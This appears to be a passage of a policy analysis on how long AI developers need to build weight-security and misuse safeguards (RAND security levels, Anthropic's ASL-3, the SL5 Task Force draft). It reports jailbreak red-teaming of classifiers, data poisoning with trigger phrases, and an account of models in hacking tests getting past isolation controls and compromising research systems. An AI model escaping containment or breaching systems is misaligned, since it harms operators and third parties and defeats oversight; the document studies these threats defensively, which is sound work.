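Thiergart gave three years as the Task Force's target, but thought the work had to be done in one to two years because AI might match human abilities in under two. The one to two years is therefore an estimate of when SL5 will be needed. Thiergart also thought the effort was "probably about three years late". If this means that work should have begun three years earlier to be ready in time, it implies a lead time of four or five years, close to SecurityWeek's figure. A passing remark in a talk is weak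 evidence, but it suggests that the one to two years should not be read as the time the job takes.

The five-year figure for SL5 is the only direct estimate of how long the work would take. None of these sources gives a figure for SL3 or SL4. SL4 presumably takes less time than SL5, since RAND's list for it relies more on technology that already exists in some form. But it still depends on chips, data centres and specialists that a company cannot obtain within a few weeks of a warning.

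Nevo's prototypes could help a company whose warning comes late. They could run a finished model but not train one from scratch, and Nevo suggests using them as emergency shelter for models found after training to need the strongest protection. If a site already existed, the company could move the weights there and stop training, and it would wait only for the site to be activated instead of the years needed to build one. Someone would still have to pay for the site before anyone knew which model would need it.

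### How far the companies had climbed

In May 2025, the month Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections, Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies were between finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. Thiergart thought a few might be starting on SL4 and some were much lower, but stressed that this was a personal estimate, since nobody publishes such ratings.

A year later, in spring 2026, the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated the leading companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. It noted that Anthropic already had some SL4-type protections. One lets only approved programs run. Another limits how much data can leave the network, though not yet in hardware as SL4 requires. The essay also listed recent lapses at Anthropic, including one in which unauthorised users reached a restricted model through a contractor's access. They did not steal the weights, but the case shows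 that a company can have advanced protections in one area and a basic weakness in another. Under RAND's levels, extra strength against one type of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere.

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were not fully at SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately replied to Reuters (*China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, The Jerusalem Post).

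Faisal writes that Anthropic disputed how the newspaper had characterised the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair objection, since much of SL3 concerns internal matters such as who can copy the weights. But according to Faisal, Anthropic's own August 2026 risk report shows that the company treated sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws, as outside the scope of its safeguards. Anthropic also said that no leading developer could yet stop them. RAND's definition of SL3 includes stopping insiders, so a rating of just below SL3 seems plausible for Anthropic. Faisal's account includes no comparable statement from OpenAI.

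The ratings of May 2025 and December 2026 don't establish how fast the two companies improved. The gain over those 18 months could be anywhere from nothing, if the companies were already solidly at SL3 at the earlier date, to almost a whole level, or about two-thirds of a level a year, if they were only finishing SL2. The ratings also come from different people, who used different methods and looked at different groups of companies.

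Even a precise figure for how long it takes to move from SL2 to SL3 would be a poor guide to the time needed for higher levels, because RAND expects cost and effort to rise significantly with each level. RAND also defines the levels by the attackers they are meant to stop, so a company can improve its security and still remain at the same level if criminals get better tools.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both still rated below SL4 in December 2026, about two and a half years after RAND published the level's requirements. Thiergart thought the most advanced companies might have started on SL4 by May 2025. If either company had, reaching SL4 takes more than 18 months at that company's level of effort.

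AI companies might have improved their security faster if they had put more effort into it. Nevo argues that they underinvest because they would suffer only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and because a company that spends heavily on security when its rivals don't will fall behind them. Nevo points out that in 2025, Google DeepMind planned to raise security only to SL2 even for models that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no concrete measures for models that made chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, also thinks the companies could do much more.

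Companies can bring dates forward when they feel a threat is close. In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that, within days, both companies brought forward to 2027 "from several years out" their planned switch to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. They still have to meet the new date. Replacing encryption is also largely a software job that follows published standards, so companies may not be able to speed up work on new chips or buildings in the same way.

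### Whether the top levels would be enough

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed on the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker. Others thought no system could significantly hinder a top state that had made the theft a priority.

The warning margin depends heavily on which security level, if any, is enough. If SL3 is enough, OpenAI and Anthropic have nearly reached it, and a margin of months might cover the remaining work. If no level is enough, no margin is wide enough either, and a company that wanted to keep a dangerous model away from the most capable states would have to avoid training it. Planning for a lead time of several years makes sense only if SL4 and SL5 give protection that SL3 does not.

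The optimists' position looks weaker. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the public record makes such attacks look rarer than they are.

Pessimists can point to a December 2026 *New York Times* report, which Reuters could not verify. According to The Jerusalem Post, US officials suspect that hackers tied to China used an AI tool to break into sensitive CIA and FBI networks. If they are right, a determined state can breach even agencies with long experience of protecting secrets. RAND's SL5 includes protection equivalent to what the US government requires for some of its most secret information, but it also requires considerably more, so the case does not show that SL5 would fail.

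Thiergart takes a middle position, arguing that strong security that might eventually fail can still make a theft much more expensive and delay it. On this view, the higher levels are worth building, but a developer should not assume that the danger ends once they are finished.

Lead time also includes testing whether SL5 works, which would be hard because commercial testers cannot fully imitate a top state's methods. Nevo therefore proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA stage attacks on the most important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and real employees' passwords. A company can't arrange such a test on its own, so its lead time depends partly on the government's timetable.

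RAND's report considers only people and organisations as attackers, but AI models have since become a threat too, which adds to the work. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models, running with reduced safeguards during tests of their hacking ability, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Thiergart had argued a year earlier that security plans should treat AI models as a new kind of insider. An isolated network must then withstand a capable attacker that is already inside it, which is harder than keeping thieves out.

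AI tools also change how fast attackers and defenders can work. OpenAI believes that defenders currently have a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help them more than it helps attackers. Nevo is less hopeful, because defenders have to evaluate new tools, approve them and coordinate their use before relying on them, while attackers can use them immediately. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. Faster exploitation is especially bad for the lower security levels. RAND's SL3 benchmark, for example, gives a company up to seven days to install critical security updates on customer-facing systems.

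How much AI shortens the climb depends on which tasks it speeds up. It could help a great deal with checking and rewriting the software that AI companies use, which is one of the larger jobs in Nevo's programme. It would help less with pouring concrete, manufacturing chips or vetting staff. If those tasks form the longest chain of dependent steps, faster software work will barely shorten the lead time, and attackers will improve in the meantime.

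## Building ASL-3: how long one set of protections took

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections show how long one finished set took to build, whereas the five-year figure for SL5 is an estimate for work that nobody has finished. Anthropic outlined the ASL-3 protections on 19 September 2023 and switched them on 20 months later, when it released its model Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. They combine security against theft of the model's weights by criminals and other non-state attackers with deployment protections against people who want the model's help with weapons.

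Twenty months is only a rough measure of the lead time. Some of the work began before the outline, some of the time may have been slack, and the finished protections covered less than Anthropic had first described.

### When each part began and ended

| Part | Described in Anthropic's plans | Work under way | Tests | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval for access to weights | July 2023 | By July 2023 | No date given | By May 2025, perhaps much earlier |
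| Approved software only on staff devices | October 2024 | No date given | No date given | By May 2025 |
| Limits on outgoing data | Not in the October 2024 plan | No date given | No date given | May 2025, in preliminary form |
| Classifiers that screen requests and answers | September 2023 in outline, October 2024 in more detail | By 2024 | 2024 to May 2025 | May 2025 |
| Exemptions for vetted users | September 2023 | By October 2024 | No date given | May 2025 |

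It is unclear when the security work began. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023), posted two months before the outline, describes two-person approval as already under way. By October 2024, Anthropic had many of its planned security measures in place, but it did not say which. Its list from that month omits limits on outgoing data. If work on those limits started after October, the first version took at most seven months. But Anthropic kept sensitive details off the list, so the work may have begun earlier.

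The deployment protections also built on earlier work. In September 2023 Anthropic already ran a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to spot harmful requests and answers. The ASL-3 outline called for "classifiers or similar technologies" but didn't specify a design. In October 2024 Anthropic described the design and said its teams were building it. The finished system therefore took at least seven months, and Anthropic has published nothing that shows how much longer it took.

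The last stage of the work is easier to date. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the company decided to have the protections ready for its next most advanced model. That left about three months. Since many of the parts already existed, this is closer to the time needed to activate the protections than to the full time needed to build them.

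The end date is uncertain too. Anthropic must have had the weights of Claude Opus 4 for some time before release in order to test the model, but does not say which controls already protected them. It is also unclear how thoroughly anyone had checked the controls. Outside auditors had reviewed the initial design of the security controls, but the standard required only plans for auditing how well they operated. When it announced the protections, Anthropic was still working to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

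### The security measures

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. Many were standard practice at other security-conscious companies, so most of the work was fitting them to Anthropic's systems.

Two-person approval means nobody has standing access to the weights. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. A thief who takes over one account still needs someone else's approval.

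The software control allows only approved programs to run on company devices, which blocks less sophisticated malware. Anthropic also required extra reviews and cryptographic signatures for some changes to sensitive code, and used Claude to help with the routine reviews.

Limits on outgoing data, which RAND also recommends, were the most experimental part. To set a limit, a company must first learn what data normally leaves its systems and why, which Anthropic says the project forced it to do. In May 2025 the limits were not yet low enough to make it very difficult to complete a theft before anyone noticed. Anthropic expected to reach that point "over time" and gave no date.

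The standard also called for about 5–10% of employees to work on security, and Anthropic had reached 5.2% when it activated the protections. Hiring may have been one of the slower tasks, especially at a growing company, where the security team has to grow just to keep the same share.

### How the classifiers work

The deployment protections are based on a method called Constitutional Classifiers. Its developers write a "constitution", a set of rules that sorts uses of the model into prohibited uses, weapons-related uses that may be acceptable, and clearly acceptable uses. A language model then generates example requests and answers for each group, and the developers use these to train other language models as classifiers that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. In the October 2024 design, the classifier updates its score as the answer appears, so the system can intervene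 before the answer is complete.

The classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's protections across a whole subject. Anthropic explains in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that it chose this focus because it expects a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon, so a trick that works for a single question would help little.

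Slower, more powerful classifiers check conversations afterwards. Anthropic also pays outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for new ones. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for exemptions.

### What the trials found

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) invited 405 red-teamers to look for weaknesses in an early version of the classifiers. A language model graded each answer they obtained against a rubric listing the points a full answer would contain, and an answer counted only if it covered a set number of them. In an estimated 3,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak that, on most of the questions, drew out about as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

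A system that refuses nearly everything would also pass such a trial, so Sharma and colleagues built a version suited to everyday use. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. They measured this version's robustness with automated tests, so the 3,000 hours of human attacks tested a different system from the one with the low refusal rate.

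Anthropic then opened a public trial with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. They needed 50 hours on average, and none took less than an estimated 33. After answering seven questions, they still needed at least three hours for the last one.

The successful attacks also tended to produce poorer answers than a model without protections. Averaged over the eight questions, the passing answers contained about 69% as many rubric points. Anthropic describes the unprotected model's scores as consistently much higher, but on one question the jailbroken answers did slightly better, at 4.8 points against 4.4. Participants moved on as soon as an answer passed. Anthropic acknowledges that this probably explains much of the gap, so a patient attacker might have got better answers.

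None of these people attacked the system that Anthropic released. The production classifiers were smaller than those in the public trial, were designed to raise fewer false alarms, and at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic tested them separately before release. On successful attacks collected from the earlier bug bounty, the new system scored 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of attacks. Red-teamers still found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic says it could fix.

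The classifiers kept improving after May 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system in which a first check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second check that uses more computing. The system also uses probes, small classifiers that run on the main model's internal activity and so need little extra computing. It uses a fortieth as much computing as a baseline that applies one large classifier to every exchange. It refuses 0.05% of real traffic, and red-teamers spent over 1,700 hours attacking it.

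That work appeared eight months after activation. A developer that had waited for classifiers this precise, with this little compute overhead, would have needed at least 28 months from the first outline. A warning margin has to cover only the time until safeguards are good enough to use, which can be well before they stop needing improvement.

Later models needed new rounds of work, but these were shorter. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it wrote that it had spent "the past few months" improving the model's safeguards before general release. It deliberately set them to be stricter than ideal. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut by about 85% the number of times biology questions sent users to a weaker model. Accepting more false alarms at first let the company release the model sooner without weakening its protections,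 although it also meant that some users with harmless questions were sent to the weaker model.

### OpenAI's biology safeguards

OpenAI went through a similar process the same year. In February 2025, it warned in the system card for its research tool, deep research, that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It expected them to cross its High threshold in the near future. On 17 July 2025, it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology, with the matching safeguards switched on. The safeguards were first in full use just under five months after the public forecast.

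The protections resembled Anthropic's. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judged whether the content was dangerous. OpenAI had put an earlier biology monitor on its o3 and o4-mini models in April, about seven weeks after the forecast. The company seems unlikely to have designed, built and tested it in that time, so some of the work had probably begun before the forecast.

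OpenAI's five months and Anthropic's 20 are not directly comparable because they are counted from different events. OpenAI first required protections for High models in its December 2023 framework, 19 months before it launched ChatGPT agent. Anthropic publicly acknowledged that its next models might need ASL-3 protections when it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three months before it activated those protections.

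| Starting point | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First published requirement | 20 months | 19 months |
| Public forecast that a model would soon need the safeguards | 3 months | 5 months |

The two companies took about the same time by either measure. The shorter figures would badly mislead a developer that has done nothing before the forecast, because both companies had already had a written requirement for more than a year, and at least Anthropic had been building safeguards for much of that time.

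### Engineering time and elapsed time

The 20 months are elapsed time. Engineering time is how long the work would take if people did it without interruptions or delays. Outsiders can only estimate engineering time, because neither company has published staff hours or a project schedule.

Anthropic seems to have had some slack. Many of the security measures were in place by October 2024, seven months before it released a model under ASL-3. The company also finished within the year or two it had predicted in 2023, and a team that expects to need a safeguard in two years has little reason to finish in one. If Claude Opus 4 had been due in mid-2024, Anthropic might have had some version of the protections ready by then.

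Small changes to the finished system are quick. Anthropic can train a new classifier in 30–40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, though deploying it may take days. In one test, after the company trained a classifier on variations of earlier attacks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. But Anthropic expects that an attack exposing a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months to fix, because stopping it might require a new kind of defence.

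The original work included more of these slow steps. In 2023 Anthropic had no tested design for classifiers that could withstand determined experts. Its researchers had to build one, let people attack it, and then build another because the first refused too many requests and cost too much to run. A larger team can run some of these experiments in parallel, but it can't use the results of a trial that hasn't finished to redesign a system. When a successful attack takes a skilled person 50 hours, a trial has to last for weeks for researchers to learn much from it.

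A developer starting today could skip some of this research, because Anthropic has published the method. An urgent effort to build deployment protections against biological misuse might take well under 20 months. That reasoning does not apply to dangers for which nobody has a working filter.

The evidence that 20 months overstates the time needed is weaker for weight security. Work on two-person approval was under way before the outline, and the limits on outgoing data were unfinished at the end of that period. Counting from July 2023, the security work took at least 22 months, an unknown part of which was spent waiting.

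### A narrower standard than the first plan

The opposite error is also possible, because a company can meet a deadline by reducing what it has to finish. The protections Anthropic activated were narrower than the 2023 outline in several ways.

In 2023, Anthropic wanted security good enough that even states could not steal its model weights "without significant expense". By 2025, its security standard did not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. It still covered terrorist groups, organised criminals, corporate spies and broad, untargeted attacks by states.

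Deployment protections shrank too. The outline required that experts attacking the model get no significant help from it on at least the most extreme chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and on cybersecurity. The May 2025 classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available for up to one day in every five to ten, though it thought they would usually give degraded answers.

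The last change came on 14 May 2025, eight days before activation, when version 2.2 of the policy took effect. In March, Anthropic had promised to protect against most insider risk and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Two-person approval is aimed at these employees, but the standard no longer required Anthropic to show that they could not steal the weights.

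Anthropic argues that the danger at this threshold comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than theft. It adds that few employees could steal a model. This is a reasonable argument about how likely theft is, but a single thief could give many people access to the model by publishing its weights.

The argument would also have been just as good in March. The timing suggests that Anthropic found during its final review that it had not met a requirement, though it does not say so. When it announced the protections, Anthropic listed defences against more sophisticated insiders as something it still had to improve. Such insiders were still out of scope in its August 2026 risk report.

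A deadline does not explain all the narrowing. Anthropic rewrote its requirements in October 2024, when no release depended on them, to specify results instead of particular measures. It had also learned more about how someone might misuse a model, and dropping work that adds little safety is good planning. But a looser standard makes it easier to declare the work finished.

The 20 months included slack, so the figure overstates how long the work took. It also covers a narrower scope than first planned, so it understates how long the original plan would have taken. Nobody can tell which error is larger without a record of staff hours. Twenty months is still a sensible planning figure for safeguards of similar difficulty, because a developer that plans for three to five months is assuming that most of the work is already done.

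ASL-3 was also an easier case than the next level, ASL-4. In 2023 Anthropic guessed that ASL-4 would have to make theft prohibitively costly even for states with help from a significant number of employees. It thought this would probably need new security research and "multiple years of advance planning".

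## Building ahead: the SL5 Task Force's plan to shorten the wait

If SL5 takes years to build and the warning comes only months before it is needed, a company can still be ready in time by finishing the slow parts before the warning. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of choosing to. About 100 people work on its technical side, including security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators.

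### An option for 2028 or 2029

The Task Force published its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues), in March 2026. It covers only the measures a company must plan years ahead. The draft builds on a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. SL5 also requires most of the controls in existing high-security standards, but the Task Force left those controls for later versions.

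The draft assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion. It is mainly meant for a company close to automating AI research, whose model may be worth more inside the company than as a product. The protected network therefore supports training and internal use, with no connection to outside networks. A company could not serve the protected model to the public, a possibility Thiergart had left open in 2025, though it could still sell weaker models from ordinary data centres. Activating SL5 would be expensive, so it makes sense to prepare for it but not switch it on until a model needs it.

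The option may come too late. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be only one to two years from building its successors on its own. If the option is ready at the end of 2028 and a company then takes six months to activate it, SL5 would be working in mid-2029, about a year and a half after the later end of the chief executive's range. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a project description by its host, the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, concedes that on the default path automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5.

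### Why the slow parts are slow

**Buildings.** Everything connected to the protected network, including researchers' terminals, would have to be inside "Red Zones". These follow ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms where people handle highly sensitive information. The walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, with soundproofing and interlocking double doors. Shielding blocks the radio signals that computers give off, and separate power equipment stops spies from monitoring the electricity supply to work out what the computers are doing. The racks that hold the weights need their own shields, which would cut the power of a radio signal by a factor of ten billion.

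All this is hard to add to a finished data centre. Engineers should build in as much of the shielding as they can during construction, and every pipe, cable and air duct has to cross the barrier without opening a gap. Existing commercial sites are unlikely to have much of this protection already. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, current standards rarely recommend enough control of stray signals except for classified work. Researchers in San Francisco who used the network would need a Red Zone there too.

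Inside the network, the most sensitive models would be kept in "Weight Enclaves", each within a single facility. As in RAND's SL4, hardware would cap how much data could leave. The cap only works if the weights are much larger than the outputs the company needs. To stay under the cap, the company could strip out a model's reasoning before sending its answer, or send only an experiment plan for a weaker model outside the enclave to carry out.

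The cap may be quick to install, but learning to work under it would probably take longer. The draft bans interactive coding inside an enclave, so researchers would have to test and sign every program before running it there. They could experiment more freely on the rest of the network, but many tools for training and studying models would need rebuilding first.

**Chips.** An AI chip normally follows instructions from a host, the main processor in its server. Under the draft, the chip must protect its data even if an attacker controls the host. The chip receives encrypted data, decrypts it internally, and encrypts the results before the host can read them. It also needs a secret key from the factory to prove its identity, encrypted links to other chips, and protection against physical tampering.

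Manufacturers have to design these features into a chip before sending it to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues estimate that this takes years, and they say customers cannot influence a design once it is finished. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have some of the features, but their memory isolation relies on the host's processor, and their security model does not cover physical attacks.

Even a chip that runs only approved operations could leak data if a hostile host combined them in a harmful order. The chip could check the order, but that needs the manufacturer's help. Alternatively, a company could merge operations into larger blocks and verify that the blocks cannot leak data, alone or in combination. It can do that in software without waiting for a new chip.

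**Staff.** The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone fills in a detailed background form modelled on the US government's, and people at the top two levels are also interviewed, along with their references. Only those at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Since every terminal is in a Red Zone, a company would have to clear a large share of its researchers to the top level or find enough top-level colleagues to escort them.

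The company also has to hire investigators and work within state privacy and employment laws, and the Task Force has not yet decided how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard. People can start work with provisional access and extra controls, which would help if time were short. But the top level requires new checks every 13 months, so a company with 500 people at that level would have to recheck about 38 a month for as long as it wanted to stay ready.

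**Suppliers.** A spy who alters a chip during manufacture can get around every later protection. The company has to know who made its parts, apply its security requirements to subcontractors, and inspect critical hardware before use, for instance with X-rays. Although it can inspect a part at any time, it can't easily reconstruct where the part has been. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* similarly predicts that a secret government AI project would need research into its supply chain and tighter security than most intelligence facilities have.

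The draft gives no schedule for individual items, so the split below is a judgment based on what each involves.

| Area | Needed before the decision to activate | Can follow the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Shielded structure, power equipment, secure offices | Moving the weights in, cutting outside connections, removing wireless devices |
| Enclaves | A site large enough for the work, tools that run inside it | Setting the data cap, banning unsigned code |
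| Chips | Factory keys, memory isolation, encrypted links, tamper protection | Checking each chip's identity, restricting the programs it runs |
| Staff | Investigators, legal arrangements, a pool of vetted people | Two-person rules, closer monitoring |
| Suppliers | Contract terms, records of where parts came from | Further inspections |

### What six months does to the margin

Suppose SL5 takes 36 months from decision to working safeguard. This is an assumed figure, but a reasonable one, since the time from the March 2026 draft to the target years is between 22 and 45 months. With growth of 1 unit a month, tests every three months, a month to decide and a test error of 2 units, the margin has to be at least

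1 × (3 + 1 + 36) + 2 = 42 units.

If the company has already built the slow parts and needs only six months to activate them, the margin is

1 × (3 + 1 + 6) + 2 = 12 units.

Cutting the margin by 30 units also makes the warning easier to design, because a test 12 units below the capability threshold can resemble the dangerous task much more closely than one 42 units below it.

The saving is larger if the schedule is uncertain. Suppose the standard deviation of the lead time is a third of its length, or 12 months for the full job and 2 months for activation, and the standard deviation of monthly growth is 0.5 units. By the safety-stock formula, a margin with a 95% chance of being enough needs about 20 extra units for the full job and about 4 for activation. The margins become roughly 62 and 16 units, a saving of 46. The building work can still run late, but a delay does less harm if there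 is time to absorb it before the warning.

A company gets part of the benefit even if the warning comes before it has finished building. For example, if the slow parts take 30 months, activation takes six, and the warning comes after 18 months of building, the company still needs 12 months to finish and six to activate, or 18 in total. The margin is then 1 × (3 + 1 + 18) + 2 = 24 units, provided the first 18 months went into the longest chain of tasks.

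To get the full saving, the company must start, on the strength of a forecast, at least 30 months before the earliest plausible warning.

### Problems that money alone may not solve

Three uncertainties in the draft affect whether six months is realistic.

A private company may not be able to vet its staff well enough on its own. Thiergart and colleagues describe their scheme as the closest feasible private equivalent to government clearances, but acknowledge that government involvement may be necessary, perhaps through classified contracts or new legal powers. A company cannot control how long either takes. If it asks for help only when the warning comes, the wait for clearances or legislation could easily exceed six months.

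The draft also requires companies to screen outside data for hidden attacks, such as text planted on the internet to teach a model to misbehave when a certain phrase appears. New data would wait in a physically separate area while software checked it, and people would review what the software flagged. But the best available detection is insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and nobody knows whether or when that will change.

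This problem is especially awkward for a plan based on late activation. A company that switches on SL5 to protect a finished model will already have trained it on unscreened data. It can scan that data later, but finding an attack there doesn't remove its effect from the model. Screening therefore has to begin before training, even if everything else can wait. Late activation also can't undo earlier leaks of secrets. Thiergart points out that an important training method may fit into a few lines of code, which a cap on outgoing data would hardly slow down.

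It is also unclear whether companies can train one model across several sites. Enclaves are not allowed to connect to each other directly, and anything above the data cap must travel on encrypted drives. Training normally involves repeatedly exchanging updates that can be as large as the model. At RAND's example limit of 5% of the weights a year, sending one full-size update would take 20 years. The draft suggests that reinforcement learning might work with one exchange of drives a day, but calls this speculative.

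Companies need the answer early because it determines what they should build. If training has to happen in one place, they need one very large shielded site with enough power for the whole run. If drives or secure long-distance links are good enough, they could use several smaller sites. A company that guesses wrong could spend years building a site it can't use for training.

### Paying for protection that may go unused

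Whether building ahead is worth the money depends on how likely a company is to need SL5 and how much a stop in training would cost. Suppose the slow parts cost $30 billion and there is an even chance that the company will need them. If it waits and the need arises, it pays the $30 billion anyway and also has to stop training for the extra 30 months. Building ahead is then cheaper on average if the stop would cost more than $30 billion, or $1 billion a month. If the chance of needing SL5 is only one in four, the stop would have to cost more than $3 billion a month.

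This leaves out the harm to everyone else if someone steals the weights, which is another reason to build ahead. It also assumes that the company would stop training. If it expects to carry on without the safeguards, it saves nothing by building them early. But a shielded data centre can do ordinary work until the company needs its protection, so the company risks only the extra cost of the shielding and security.

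Some of the preparation is much cheaper. A company can ask manufacturers for chip features, write supplier contracts and test its research tools on an isolated network long before it commits to a building. Chip features are an especially good place to start because they have long lead times and several customers could share the design cost.

Much of the benefit goes to people outside the company, which is an argument for public money. Nevo's proposed national programme also aims to create an option, and could remove several bottlenecks that companies can't easily remove themselves. The government would:

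- release or license protections against tampering that it has so far kept from industry
- map the supply chain from factory to data centre, including shipping routes, and perhaps keep a reserve of critical parts
- develop staff screening for AI companies, with changes to employment law if necessary, following a precedent from the nuclear industry
- speed up clearances for key staff so that intelligence agencies can warn them about specific threats
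- check whether it could convert existing government or commercial sites

Nevo's small prototype sites would shelter a model in an emergency. Builders would also learn how long the shielding takes and what it costs, and staff would practise working inside. That experience would make the schedule more predictable, which would reduce the safety stock in the margin. But the prototypes would run only finished models, so they would not show whether a company can train a leading model under SL5. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a set of proposals on AI and national security, recommends a similar pilot project run by government and industry.

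For full-scale sites, Nevo suggests government ownership with public-private operation, modeled on the US national laboratories. Several companies might then share the cost of an option that few would use at the same time. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) likewise argues that the companies' security should be a national responsibility rather than a private business decision.

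### Progress since June 2026

The draft is still close to its original form. The web edition of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), updated on 4 June, lists 43 controls in ten families and keeps the 2028/2029 target. In July, Thiergart presented the work at a workshop on AI data centre security held by NIST (2026). A colleague presented AI705, which adapts the intelligence agencies' building rules to AI data centres. RAND also presented a standard for SL3, which may be more immediately useful to companies that have not fully reached that level.

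The US government has begun its own work on standards. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the same month, examines threats and gaps and makes basic recommendations. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, the draft responds to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. A NIST standard could give chip makers and builders common requirements, but this first draft of an analysis is still some way from a standard.

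The task force also plans to build a prototype SL5 data centre within the year with leading AI companies, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a recruitment notice from a research training programme. The work includes physical tests of the site and measurements of researchers' productivity on an isolated network. The productivity measurements could matter as much as the physical tests, because a company that expects SL5 to cripple its research will be reluctant to activate it. Simplify's *Security Level 5*, an entry on a job-listing site and so a weak source, puts the test site at 1–2 megawatts, which is far too small to train a leading model.

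No company appears to have publicly promised to meet the standard. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the March draft, but Thiergart and colleagues note that this does not imply endorsement. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), Anthropic had begun two "moonshot" security research projects by April. Anthropic (2026) set targets for them in September and explained that it might one day face the world's best-resourced attackers. These projects could contribute to something like SL5, but they are not a commitment to build it.

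Nobody has yet shown that a company can activate SL5 in six months. The nearest precedent is Anthropic's ASL-3, where the last stage took about three months with many parts already in place. SL5 is far more demanding. Before the warning or within the same six months, a company at about SL3 would also have to add all the ordinary high-security controls that the draft leaves out.

Someone also has to check that everything works, and some checks are getting faster. Anthropic (2026) reported in October that an automated system for attacking its biological weapons filters had matched or beaten the best human attack in all 24 comparisons. The system took one to two days, while the human contests took weeks or months. Tests of buildings, guards and staff are harder to automate. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and the Task Force has not decided whether that gives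 meaningful assurance. If government inspectors had to certify them instead, their schedule would count towards the six months.

A timed drill would be a better guide than any of these comparisons. A company could move a real model into the prototype, cut the outside connections and let government testers attack it. It would count the days from the decision until the site passed. If that took twelve months instead of six, the margin in the example would have to be 18 units, 50% more than the plan allows.

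## How much margin each lead time needs at measured rates of growth

The examples so far have assumed that ability grows by one abstract unit a month. To set a real warning level, a developer needs a measured unit and a current growth rate. At the growth rates of late 2026, allowing 20 months to build safeguards means setting the warning level at the ability of a model far weaker than the dangerous one, and allowing three years means setting it at a level that models already on sale have reached.

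### Three measures of progress

METR measures the length of task that a model can complete. It pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and times the successful attempts. A model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a human needs. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. The model itself usually works several times faster, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

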